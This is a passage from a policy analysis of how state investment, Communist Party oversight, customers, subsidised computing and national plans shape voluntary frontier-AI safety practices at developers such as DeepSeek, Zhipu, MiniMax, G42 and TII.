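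Graylin and colleagues called DeepSeek "partially state-owned" after the first round, when the state's known stake was about 0.28%. The label was accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the state had a real say in running the company. After the second round, Liang held about 67.4% of the company directly and indirectly, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). He also controls the general partner that runs the new investors' partnership. China Mobile invested about 8 billion yuan, eight times the national fund's first-round investment, and apparently got no vote in return.

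The state may have accepted so little because Liang had plenty of other offers. World Journal reports that investors had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information, and that some state investors stayed out because of the partnership structure. Officials may also have felt no need for votes in a company they can influence in other ways, though the decisions to stay out suggest that at least some state investors wanted better terms.

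None of the reported terms concerns safety. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek's management told potential investors it would put research ahead of early profits. According to Jiang's source, Liang said the company wanted to do anything relevant to making its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. If that account is accurate, DeepSeek's willingness to run dangerous-capability evaluations depends largely on whether Liang considers them part of building intelligent models.

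The arrangement may even weaken DeepSeek's incentive to be careful. State investors now have more than 20 billion yuan at risk, so officials have a financial reason to rescue the company after an accident, which is how a soft budget constraint develops. Most of the state investors have no votes with which to insist on precautions. Private investors can't insist on them either, although some have pressed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge for its products. But the lock-up protects Liang from investors who want a quick sale, which would help him if he wanted to delay a release.

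DeepSeek also plans to list in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues found that Beijing is reluctant to let leading firms list abroad, so investors who want to sell their shares depend on a domestic market that the state regulates. A listing would require DeepSeek to disclose more about its finances and ownership, but not necessarily about its safety tests.

### Customers as a source of influence

A state investor without voting rights can still matter to a developer as a customer or supplier. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres and sell services to millions of businesses. Most of the industrial companies that invested in DeepSeek wanted to work with it on later applications, according to World Journal. If DeepSeek came to depend on the telecom operators for computing power or sales, they could influence it without voting rights.

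Zhipu has had public investors for longer. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă* reported that in March 2025 Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including a state-backed Hangzhou fund. Three months earlier, the state-backed Zhongguancun Science City had joined a 3 billion yuan round. Zhipu said it would use the Hangzhou money partly to serve businesses in the surrounding province and the Yangtze delta, so the city gained a supplier for local firms as well as a stake in the company.

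Zhipu's listing prospectus shows that about 85% of its 2024 revenue came from systems installed on customers' premises. This arrangement suits state enterprises and public bodies with strict data rules. These customers have obvious reasons to ask for reliability, data protection and content control, but fewer to ask whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Zhipu also has more difficulty monitoring these systems for misuse, even if they had safeguards when delivered.

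MiniMax depends on foreign customers, who provided more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to its prospectus. Much of that revenue came from consumer apps. These customers can leave, and foreign courts can order the company to pay damages. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California over copyrighted characters in its video generator. The case shows that MiniMax faces legal pressure from abroad, but the plaintiffs were protecting their own property. Someone harmed by a cyberattack would find it much harder to prove that a particular model had made it possible.

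Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had published the safety framework it had promised. Zhipu made its promise at the Seoul summit, and MiniMax made one later. If foreign revenue led to more work on severe risks, MiniMax should have been ahead. This is only one measure, and MiniMax might do more testing in private. But publishing a framework would have been an easy way to reassure foreign customers, and MiniMax apparently didn't think they would reward it for doing so.

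### Subsidised and allocated computing power

Chinese governments also help developers obtain computing power. Some give companies vouchers that cover part of their data-centre bills, and the central government is building a national network to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes both and calls the allocation of AI chips among companies inefficient. Graylin and colleagues report that local governments provide only limited computing resources, and that firms often value access to city and provincial leaders more.

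A general computing voucher cuts the cost of safety tests and training by the same proportion. If it covers 40% of the bill, the lab pays 60 yuan for a 100-yuan run, whether the run trains a model or tests one. Testing increases only if managers decide to spend some of the saving on it. A voucher valid only for dangerous-capability evaluations would make them cheaper relative to training. Officials could offer one without knowing how to run the tests, though they would need some way to check that a lab hadn't labelled ordinary work as safety testing.

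Under allocation, a lab can't buy more chips at any price, so it must give up some training to run a test. This trade-off explains the complaint Graylin heard that scarcity leads labs to cut corners on safety. A hypothetical lab with 10,000 chips uses 2% of them, or 200, for testing. If it loses half its chips and keeps the same percentage, it has 100 for testing. But it could keep all 200 by raising the share to 4%, which would leave 4,800 chips for everything else. So although the shortage makes testing harder, managers still decide whether to cut it.

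That reply is weaker for expensive tests. If testing had used 20% of the original chips, the same amount of testing would take 40% of what was left, and few companies would do that while rivals were catching up. Scarcity therefore explains missing studies of long autonomous tasks better than it explains missing question-and-answer tests on biology.

Officials don't control all the chips that Chinese labs depend on. Graylin and colleagues found that training the most capable Chinese models still relies largely on advanced Nvidia-class hardware that labs reach through partners abroad. The state has more influence over the move to Chinese chips, which it wants for self-reliance. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other chip companies make their products better at running large models, according to Mint. Adapting a model to those chips takes engineers' time, and at a small laboratory the same engineers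 might otherwise be building safety tests. RAND describes a trade-off between rapid progress on models and long-term resilience to sanctions, and safety testing has to compete with both for resources.

DeepSeek's new funding makes it easier to check the argument that a shortage of resources explains why it publishes no risk evaluations. The company has raised more than 150 billion yuan in two rounds and plans to spend it on research and computing infrastructure. American rules still prevent it from buying some chips, but the money can pay for biologists, security specialists and outside testers. If DeepSeek still doesn't publish any risk evaluations, lack of money won't be a convincing explanation.

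### State-backed developers in the Gulf and Russia

G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), two Abu Dhabi developers close to the government, both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. G42 is a technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and its shareholders include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. TII is a government research body that makes the open-weight Falcon models. G42 published its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* in February 2025, but TII had not published a framework by the end of that year.

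G42's framework covers two threats: help with biological weapons, and offensive cyber operations. It sets levels of safeguards for deployment and for model security. G42 must restrict a model's use if it can't provide the deployment safeguards the model needs, and must pause further development if it can't provide the security. An internal board of executives oversees these rules, but they are only company policy, which G42 can rewrite.

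American investment is a better explanation than state ownership for why G42 published and TII didn't, since the government directs TII at least as closely. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding agreement on secure and responsible AI, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Members of the US Congress had been questioning G42's ties to China, so G42 had a strong reason to show it could be trusted.

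Dependence on American chips explains less by itself, because TII also trained its large Falcon models on Nvidia chips, which it rented through Amazon. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, is a similar case. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. These conditions give a buyer reason to guard its data centres and account for its chips, but not to test whether its models could help with biological weapons. Humain was founded too late to sign the Seoul commitments, and it had not published a frontier framework by the end of 2025.

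| Developer | State tie | American chips | Large American shareholder | Signed in Seoul | Framework by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Chaired by a senior official; sovereign fund among owners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TII | Government institute | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Humain | Created by a sovereign fund | Yes | No | Founded later | No |
| Sber | State holds just over half | Sanctions bar purchases | No | No | No |

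Sber, the Russian state bank that develops the GigaChat models, signed a national code of AI ethics in 2021. The code sets general principles such as human oversight, but no capability thresholds or rules for halting development. Sber's record could reflect either state ownership or isolation from American companies, so it doesn't help distinguish between these two explanations.

G42 is a single case, and American shareholders aren't necessary for a framework, since Naver, a private South Korean company, published one without a large American owner. When G42's framework appeared, the company's own models were well behind the frontier and unlikely to cross the thresholds, so its promise to pause did little to test whether it would hold back a model.

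State control may also have made American pressure more effective in Abu Dhabi. The government wanted American chips and investment, and it had enough influence over G42 to make the company change quickly. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, an expensive step that a more independent firm might have resisted. Foreign pressure may therefore work better on a state-backed developer when its government wants something from the country applying the pressure.

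### What ownership predicts by itself

Ownership alone predicts very little about whether a developer will publish a safety framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the government supports, helped to write one for other developers to adopt, but TII, another government institute, had not produced the one it promised. Two commercial firms, Zhipu, which has municipal investors, and MiniMax, which has foreign customers, had not published their promised frameworks either. A developer that publishes a framework may also not follow it.

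A government with most of a developer's votes would prevail in a disagreement. It could order the developer to test more or to release sooner, and we can't tell from the shareholding which it would choose. The state has perhaps 4% or 5% of DeepSeek's shares and a much smaller percentage of the votes. If officials have much influence over how DeepSeek tests and releases its models, it must come mainly from something other than those votes.

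## Party oversight inside companies

The Communist Party has organisations inside most large Chinese technology firms, including firms in which the state owns no shares. Officials can summon executives, halt a stock-market listing or stop an engineer from travelling abroad. The documented uses of these powers mostly concern political content, market power and the protection of technology. There is no known case of a party organisation asking an AI developer for a dangerous-capability evaluation, or preventing one.

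### What a party organisation can do

Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for party organisations in all companies and requires companies to supply the "necessary conditions" for their activities. A firm that employs at least three party members is supposed to form a branch, which becomes a party committee once membership passes 100. Members normally elect the leaders, but a higher party body can appoint them if it decides that conditions aren't ready for an election. Ma (2024) finds in *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* that officials seldom punish firms that fail to form a branch, especially if the firms attract little attention.

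The party secretary is often one of the firm's own managers. According to official figures that Ma cites, senior managers held the post in 76.7% of 722 important internet companies. At the games company NetEase in 2023, the secretary was one of twelve vice-presidents, and neither the chief executive nor any board member sat on the party committee. A secretary like this would probably hear about a risky product launch, but might also want it to succeed.

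Party organisations have no formal power over a private firm's business decisions. They can recommend party members for senior posts and pass on staff complaints to party officials outside the firm. Party guidelines also suggest that managers invite the party secretary to important meetings. The Nation's *What's Left of Communism in China?* describes guidelines that go further and require private companies to accept the Party's decision-making power over personnel, but says their practical meaning was not yet clear. NetEase's director of public affairs told visiting researchers that the party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions. That may be true, but NetEase has American shareholders, which gives it a reason to play down the Party's influence when speaking to foreigners.

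In a state enterprise, the party committee has real authority. The Party's 2019 *Regulations on the Work of Grassroots Organizations of State-owned Enterprises*, published by Xinhua, require the committee to discuss major business matters before the board or the managers decide them. One person generally serves as both party secretary and chairman, and committee members who sit on the board must carry out the committee's decisions. A party committee at China Mobile, which develops its own AI models, could therefore insist on safety tests as part of the company's AI strategy, while one at Alibaba could only recommend them.

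Private firms have moved slightly towards the state model. Between 2015 and 2022, about half of the private companies listed in mainland China amended their charters to mention the Party. About 82% of those companies used the standard wording from the Company Law. The other 18%, or about 9% of all listed private firms, gave the Party more extensive powers. NetEase escaped the pressure to amend its charter because its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, but DeepSeek may face it because it plans to list in Shanghai.

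Since the late 2010s, most Chinese provinces and cities have set up special party committees for the internet sector. As Ma explains, the head of each committee also runs the local office of the internet regulator and is deputy head of the local propaganda department. A party secretary at an internet company therefore reports to people who spend much of their time on online content. These officials could also ask about biological weapons, but their jobs give them more reason to ask what a chatbot says about Xi Jinping.

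Ma's survey of China's top 100 internet firms in 2020 found that 76 of the 89 private firms had a party organisation, including every private firm in the top 30. The 13 with no public sign of one were mostly smaller firms, and few of them provided content. One of the 13 was Kunlun Tech, a games company that earned 70% of its revenue abroad. The Party seems to have concentrated on firms that could influence domestic opinion.

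### The 1% shares at ByteDance and Alibaba

A special management share gives the state more formal rights than a party organisation does. In April 2021 ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary sold 1% of its shares to a company under a state-backed internet fund. A government official, Wu Shugang, joined the subsidiary's board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner ByteDance*. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, says the investments in ByteDance and the microblogging company Sina let the government appoint a director and veto important corporate decisions.

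Alibaba made two similar deals. In September 2022, an investment vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group bought 1% of a subsidiary of Youku, Alibaba's video service, and one of the group's managers joined the board, Sawt Beirut reports. A few months later, a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration took 1% of another subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao. The NZ Herald reports that the Cyberspace Administration wanted tighter control over content at Youku and at Alibaba's web browser business. It also reports that the rights attached to many such deals are unclear, although China's media regulator advised state investors in 2016 to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

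All three deals came before the companies launched their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Oster and Osawa describe the ByteDance stake as part of a wider effort to oversee social media and news. A director appointed for that purpose might have no say over the team that trains AI models, which may be in a different subsidiary.

Even if a veto did cover model releases, it could only block decisions. The state's director could make the company run an evaluation only by refusing to approve a launch until the results came in. That would be a strong bargaining position, but nobody has reported an official using it this way.

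| | Party organisation in a private firm | Party committee in a state enterprise | Special management share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts for the Party or state | Staff, often led by a senior manager | Usually the chairman, as party secretary | A director chosen by a state investor |
| Power over business decisions | Advice and recommendations | Discusses major matters before the board | A board vote and, in some cases, vetoes |
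| Power to require a safety test | None | Yes, through the board | Only by blocking a launch, if the veto covers it |

### Summonses, fines and travel limits

Officials can also pressure a firm without using any of these positions. In 2025, for example, the government reportedly pressed the online retailer JD.com to buy goods from struggling exporters (The Diplomat, 2025). The article was about a new law to protect private business, which itself requires adherence to the Party's leadership.

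Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma is the best-known case of a founder in trouble. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai and accused the state banks of a "pawnshop mentality". Regulators summoned him, and within two weeks of the speech they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which had expected to raise about $37 billion. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba about 18.2 billion yuan for monopolistic practices and barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers. Alibaba had had a party branch since 2000, and Ma was a party member, but neither protected the company. MERICS's *Party-state capitalism under Xi* concludes that Beijing tolerates the dominance of large private firms only while they actively align themselves with party politics.

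People often cite Jack Ma's case to explain why Chinese founders are careful in public. But Ma was asking for looser rules, and regulators could say they were protecting the financial system from him. A founder who warned that AI might escape human control would be asking for more caution, though the warning could still cause trouble if it implied that officials had approved something dangerous. The lesson for founders is therefore to avoid criticising regulators in public, which leaves some room to talk about risk in general.

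AI developers have had an easier time than the platform companies did. ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider says they have faced nothing like the treatment of Jack Ma or DiDi. But regulators do investigate them. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to the American model Claude, according to a report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). A firm that read this news would learn to be careful about where it sends user data.

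Travel limits affect individual researchers more directly. In May 2026, Bloomberg's sources said that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. Officials choose people by their importance to the country and not just by rank, according to the Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By September the rule also covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect that month allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological" security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

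The travel limits are mainly meant to stop technology leaking abroad, but they could also discourage safety work. A detailed report on what a model can do in a cyberattack would reveal something about Chinese capabilities to foreigners, so a researcher who needs permission to travel has a reason not to publish one. Engineers at American labs who object to a release can resign and speak out, and some have signed open letters while still employed. A Chinese engineer on the travel list has more to lose by doing either, because the limits also make it harder to take a job abroad.

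### What studies of party ties measure

Several quantitative studies link party organisations to better corporate conduct. In *Social Insurance with Chinese Characteristics*, Dong, Luo and Wei (2016) found from survey data that private firms with party branches did more to provide social insurance for their staff. Yu and Chen (2021) found a similar link with charitable giving, and other researchers have reported links with green innovation.

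We can learn little about voluntary safety work from these results. Chinese law already requires employers to pay for social insurance, so firms that pay more may just be complying better. Donations are voluntary, but officials can ask for them and count them. Both measure what a firm spends, not whether anyone is safer. The studies fit the multitask theory quite well, since a party branch may be good at getting a firm to do what officials can easily see.

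Comparing firms with and without party organisations has another weakness. Ma's figures show that the largest internet firms all had one, so there are no similar firms without one to compare them with. Among smaller firms, those without one more often sold services to businesses or earned their money abroad. Any difference in conduct could therefore come from size, sector or customers. A better study would follow the same firms before and after they formed a party organisation. The dates are available, but 57 of the 76 firms in Ma's sample formed their first one in 2013 or later, when the Party was also tightening its control of the whole sector.

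*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compares worker deaths at listed Chinese companies with and without politically connected senior executives, such as those who had held a government post. In the preferred estimate, the death rate at connected companies was two to three times as high, and the pattern also held in comparisons of the same company over time. In years without a fatal accident, connected companies had fewer reported safety violations. Fisman and Wang suggest that connections let firms avoid costly safety measures. The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces where officials needed to meet safety targets to win promotion.

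This study is better evidence about safety, but it concerns executives' connections rather than party organisations. A company might also hire a former official just as it takes on more dangerous work, which would make the connection look more harmful than it is. Still, the study shows how closeness to the state can protect a firm from inspectors. An AI developer whose party secretary knows the local regulator well might get the same protection.

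### A monitor for safety, or for politics?

The best argument for party oversight is that it gives worried employees another way to be heard. Ma notes that party organisations keep local officials informed of employees' opinions and grievances. An engineer who thought a model was unsafe could go to the party secretary without leaking anything to the press, and the warning might reach officials with the power to stop the launch. Some firms already have people suited to handling such warnings. At CVTE, a large private electronics maker, the party committee member responsible for discipline is also the company's director of risk control.

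The Party's leaders have also shown some interest in severe risks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" of AI in a public speech. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, but doubts whether it shows concern about the dangers that AI safety researchers usually have in mind. If officials began to ask about loss of control, party organisations could quickly raise it in hundreds of firms.

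The recorded work of party organisations has mostly been political. During two Party congresses, NetEase's party committee guided a team that checked news and advertising, and it made more than 200 suggestions. When the microblogging service Sina Weibo set up a party committee in 2015, it placed party members in content moderation jobs. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Matt Sheehan says AI firms also spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content.

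In one recent exception, according to Sheehan, MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code after a campaign by the Cyberspace Administration. The order came from the regulator, not a party organisation, and MiniMax was complying rather than acting voluntarily. Still, the case shows that officials who usually police content can also demand cybersecurity safeguards.

On this evidence, party oversight probably directs a firm's attention more towards political risk than towards severe risks. But the evidence is skewed, because companies advertise their party activities to please officials, while a private warning about a dangerous model would leave no public trace. Most of the examples also come from social media and games companies, where officials worry mainly about content.

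### What founders say in public

Some senior people at Chinese AI firms speak publicly about sensitive subjects, which may be a sign that party oversight has not silenced them. In January 2026 senior figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a state-organised internet conference that he was worried about AI's effect on society and that AI could eventually take most jobs.

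In July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued in an internal letter seen by Bloomberg that frontier AI should stay open to everyone and that security comes from broad participation and oversight. His position may differ from the government's, since Beijing was considering limits on China's best open models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*. But Tang was writing to his own staff, and Zhipu's business benefits from openness. The letter suggests that a founder can disagree with a policy while officials are still debating it, but it doesn't show that he could safely accuse them of ignoring a danger.

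Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts have considerable freedom to comment when the leadership has not settled on a view. Founders may have less freedom because they could lose their companies. But they may also say nothing about severe risks because they think the risks are far off, as many people in Chinese companies reportedly do, or because they do not want to frighten customers. American executives also have reasons to speak that have little to do with freedom, such as influencing legislation. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public about anything, so his silence on AI risk is very weak evidence that the Party has told him to keep quiet.

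## National plans and the targets officials must meet

China's national plans give officials numerical targets for AI adoption and the growth of the digital economy, but none for AI safety. Officials who provide funding, cheap electricity and public contracts therefore have more reason to ask a developer about jobs and customers than about dangerous capabilities. It is less clear whether this reduces voluntary safety work, because the government also funds some safety research and its plans reward putting AI to use more than building the most capable model.

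### From the cabinet to the firm

The best-known target is part of the AI+ initiative, which China's cabinet, the State Council, announced in August 2025. Under *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, phones, robots, home appliances and wearables.

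The State Council didn't define the rate. It could mean the share of people who use such products, the share of firms, or the share of new phones sold with an assistant installed, and some of these would be much easier to raise than others. Under any of these definitions, a developer helps to meet the target by getting its products into use. Making a model better or safer helps only if more people use it as a result, which for safety means people who had stayed away out of fear.

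The State Council told the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, to coordinate the initiative, and told every region and ministry to adapt it to local conditions. Ministries then wrote their own versions, including the NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) and, for schools, the Ministry of Education's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026). In manufacturing, officials must select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. The next sentence includes a promise to improve safety and security governance "comprehensively", but gives no figure for it.

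Firms that help can get money, discounted electricity, data and customers. RAND describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, as well as local pilot zones and state-backed laboratories from Shanghai to Shenzhen. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. It also reports that Beijing subsidises users' access to models and buys some licences outright. One firm told Graylin and colleagues that it had free access to health data on roughly 300 million patients a year. The AI+ document does not make any of this support conditional on testing for severe risks.

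### What local leaders gain

Local leaders have reasons of their own to support AI firms. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. This comes from one visitor's notes on a conference in Shanghai, and the notes don't give the weight of each measure. An official assessment form would be much better evidence, but the list fits what local governments offer to firms.

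Suppose a city helps a developer install AI agents in its hospitals. The developer hires staff, pays local tax and files patents, so three of the four measures improve within a year or two. A study of whether the developer's model could help someone make a pathogen improves none of those three. It might protect social stability, the fourth measure, but only if the accident it prevents would have happened in that city before the mayor moved to another post. If the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, a mayor who stayed for three years would have about a 3% chance of facing one. With an open-weight model, the harm could just as easily occur in another province or country, where it might not count against the mayor.

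The same four measures can also slow adoption. An agent that replaces clerks counts towards the 70% target but against job creation, and large layoffs threaten social stability. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that the new national plan repeatedly addresses AI's effect on employment and calls for monitoring it and retraining workers. A mayor who wants to hold back an AI product may therefore find job losses a stronger justification than the dangers that a frontier safety framework covers.

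### Safety in three national plans

The State Council's first national AI plan, published in 2017, set a 2025 deadline for China to have an initial set of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety risks. It also set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology was in charge of carrying out the plan.

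The AI+ document also includes safety among its fourteen supporting and implementing measures. The safety item covers opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, and calls for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It also calls for "industry self-discipline", which leaves some room for voluntary practice. But the item has no deadline, and no ministry is responsible for it beyond the NDRC's general duty to coordinate.

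EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* lists 20 main indicators. Eight are binding, and the government must divide responsibility for them among particular regions and departments. The other twelve are "anticipatory", so officials need only create favourable conditions for reaching them. The closest indicator to an AI target is an anticipatory one for the core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5%. No indicator concerns AI safety. The two in the security category, both binding, are for grain and energy.

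Outside the table of indicators, the plan contains more on AI safety than its predecessor. The 14th plan had only a brief reference to innovation in safety technology, according to Concordia AI. The 15th has provisions on managing risk throughout an AI system's life, strengthening algorithm registration and security assessment, and dividing liability among developers, operators and users. The only specific risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

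| | 2017 AI plan | AI+ initiative (2025) | 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main growth target | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 |
| Safety commitment | First AI laws; ability to assess and control risks | Monitoring, warning and emergency response | Risk management over the whole life of a system |
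| Number for safety | None | None | None |
| Deadline for safety | 2025 | None | None before the plan ends in 2030 |
| Office responsible for safety | None beyond the ministry leading the plan | None beyond the NDRC's coordinating role | None |

The lack of a numerical target for AI safety doesn't prove that officials neglect it. Instruments can measure fine particles in city air, so the Five-Year Plan has a binding target to cut them from 28 micrograms per cubic metre to below 27. There is no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping human control. A bad measure could do harm. If officials judged a developer by its number of evaluations, the developer would have good reason to run many that take little effort.

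This defence doesn't explain the lack of deadlines and responsible offices. The State Council could have told one ministry to write rules for dangerous-capability evaluations by 2027 without knowing how to score the results. Chinese officials have also long used crude safety numbers in other industries, such as death quotas in coal mining. The growth targets, however, are weaker than they look. The AI+ document sets no penalty for missing its 70% target, and the Five-Year Plan doesn't include AI growth among its binding targets. Jobs and tax revenue, which local leaders would want anyway, probably put more pressure on them than the national percentages do.

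### The AI law that left the agenda

A comprehensive AI law could have made an office responsible for severe risks and made some voluntary safety work a legal duty. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would draft one, and scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published their own version within months, according to DigiChina. The State Council's 2024 plan scheduled the official draft for submission to the legislature that year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), but the draft never became public.

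In 2025 the State Council dropped the AI law from its legislative plan. Geopolitechs (2025) quotes the legal scholar Zhang Linghan as noting that the new plan only promised to advance legislation for AI's sound development. Zhang did not see this as a retreat. In essays summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she argued that legislative plans are not rigid and that AI needs changes across many laws more than it needs one new law. Her view carries some weight because she led one of the expert drafts of the law, and so had no obvious reason to welcome its removal.

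Later events mostly support her. "Shelved" is a fair word for the comprehensive AI law, though "abandoned" would be too strong. The legislature put AI into an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, and the draft covered support for research, algorithms and computing infrastructure as well as ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety regulation, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). AI legislation also stayed in the National People's Congress's work plans for 2025 and 2026, though no official draft had appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. In March 2026 Concordia AI saw no sign that a comprehensive law was imminent.

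Scholars have kept drafting AI laws, though none of their proposals binds developers. The Academy of Social Sciences draft would create an AI regulator, put separate duties on developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and require licences for high-risk activities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that an updated expert draft in 2025 added protection for whistleblowers. This would matter a good deal for voluntary practice, since employees are often the first to know that a firm is cutting corners. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University proposed a much shorter "basic law" of general principles, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes as the third such proposal. Concordia AI's October 2026 briefing again covered expert drafts.

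If firms adopt voluntary safety measures to avoid a law, they should have done less once the law was dropped. Zhipu's record is consistent with this, because it promised a safety framework while the law was on the official schedule and has not published one. But other signatories, including TII in Abu Dhabi, also missed the same promise, so Zhipu's case is not enough to blame the dropping of the law. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its framework after the law had left the agenda, but it has government support and little to fear from regulation, so its timing is weak evidence of how commercial firms behave.

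### Do the plans push safety aside?

The argument that growth targets crowd out voluntary safety work is that officials reward the tasks they can measure. Growth targets reach firms through several layers of government, and officials at each layer can attach funding to them. For example, a ministry can count the 1,000 benchmark enterprises, and a city can compete to host them. Local officials have no comparable result to report when the call is for better safety governance in general.

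The problem is clearest with open release. The State Council's AI+ document calls for ways to evaluate and reward contributions to open-source AI, and encourages universities to count them towards course credits and staff achievements. A researcher can gain credit for publishing a model's parameters, but the document has no matching reward for first checking whether the model is dangerous. Nobody can recall published parameters, so that check needs to happen before release. The State Council also wants better systems for tolerating errors when firms try out new applications. Tolerating errors makes sense for a factory scheduling tool but is a poor rule for a model that might help with a cyberattack.

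Local support can also increase competition. Graylin and colleagues counted more than 200 robotics firms at the 2026 conference, in a sector whose members describe its competition as ruinous. The previous year's exhibition had more than 100 AI models, though the number has since fallen sharply. If many cities each want a champion, many firms stay in the market. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, more competitors means less safety. Consolidation should ease this pressure, unless cities keep weak firms in business to protect local jobs.

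Still, vague safety language in the plans sometimes leads to concrete work. The State Council's AI+ document called for emergency response systems, and in late 2025 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that a leading standards body had released guidelines for AI emergencies. The standards body may have started before the document came out, so the plan may not have prompted the guidelines, which mention frontier risks only briefly. The NDRC, whose main job is economic growth, also called for an "AI safety risk prevention and control framework" in its 2026 work report.

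The state also pays for research on severe risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a national AI safety association launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, while the government was also promoting AI as a source of economic growth. Zhang and colleagues cite an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations are converging with American and British ones. Commercial developers could use the methods from this research at little cost.

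Zhang and colleagues summarise a study by Siddiqui and others that compared more than 40 Chinese and American policy documents in the original languages. It found that American labs defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese labs acknowledged the practice but hadn't adopted it systematically. A study of documents can miss tests that firms keep private. Still, if Chinese labs know about the methods, the gap is more likely to come from weak incentives or low concern about the risks than from ignorance.

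Low concern is a serious alternative explanation, and it applies to officials too. The think tank that tested the coding models accepts that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. An official who shares that view would leave severe risks out of a plan even if nobody were judging him on growth. Officials' views may also be changing. In the July 2026 speech in which he mentioned loss of control, Xi also called for laws, monitoring and early warning, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI. By September the regulator was warning about loss of control and about AI's use in biology, according to Concordia AI, and the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework had appeared. The leadership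 finished the Five-Year Plan before all of this, so the plan is already a slightly dated guide to what officials worry about.

The stronger argument for the plans is that they reduce the pressure on developers to race. RAND contrasts Washington's talk of a race to artificial general intelligence with Beijing's focus on economic applications. The Five-Year Plan includes "exploring pathways towards general AI", but it sets no date or measure for this, and Concordia AI reads the wording as deliberately cautious. A firm that earns its subsidies by installing agents in factories loses less by releasing its next model three months late than a firm whose business depends on being first. If the plans do reduce this pressure, developers could do more testing before release.

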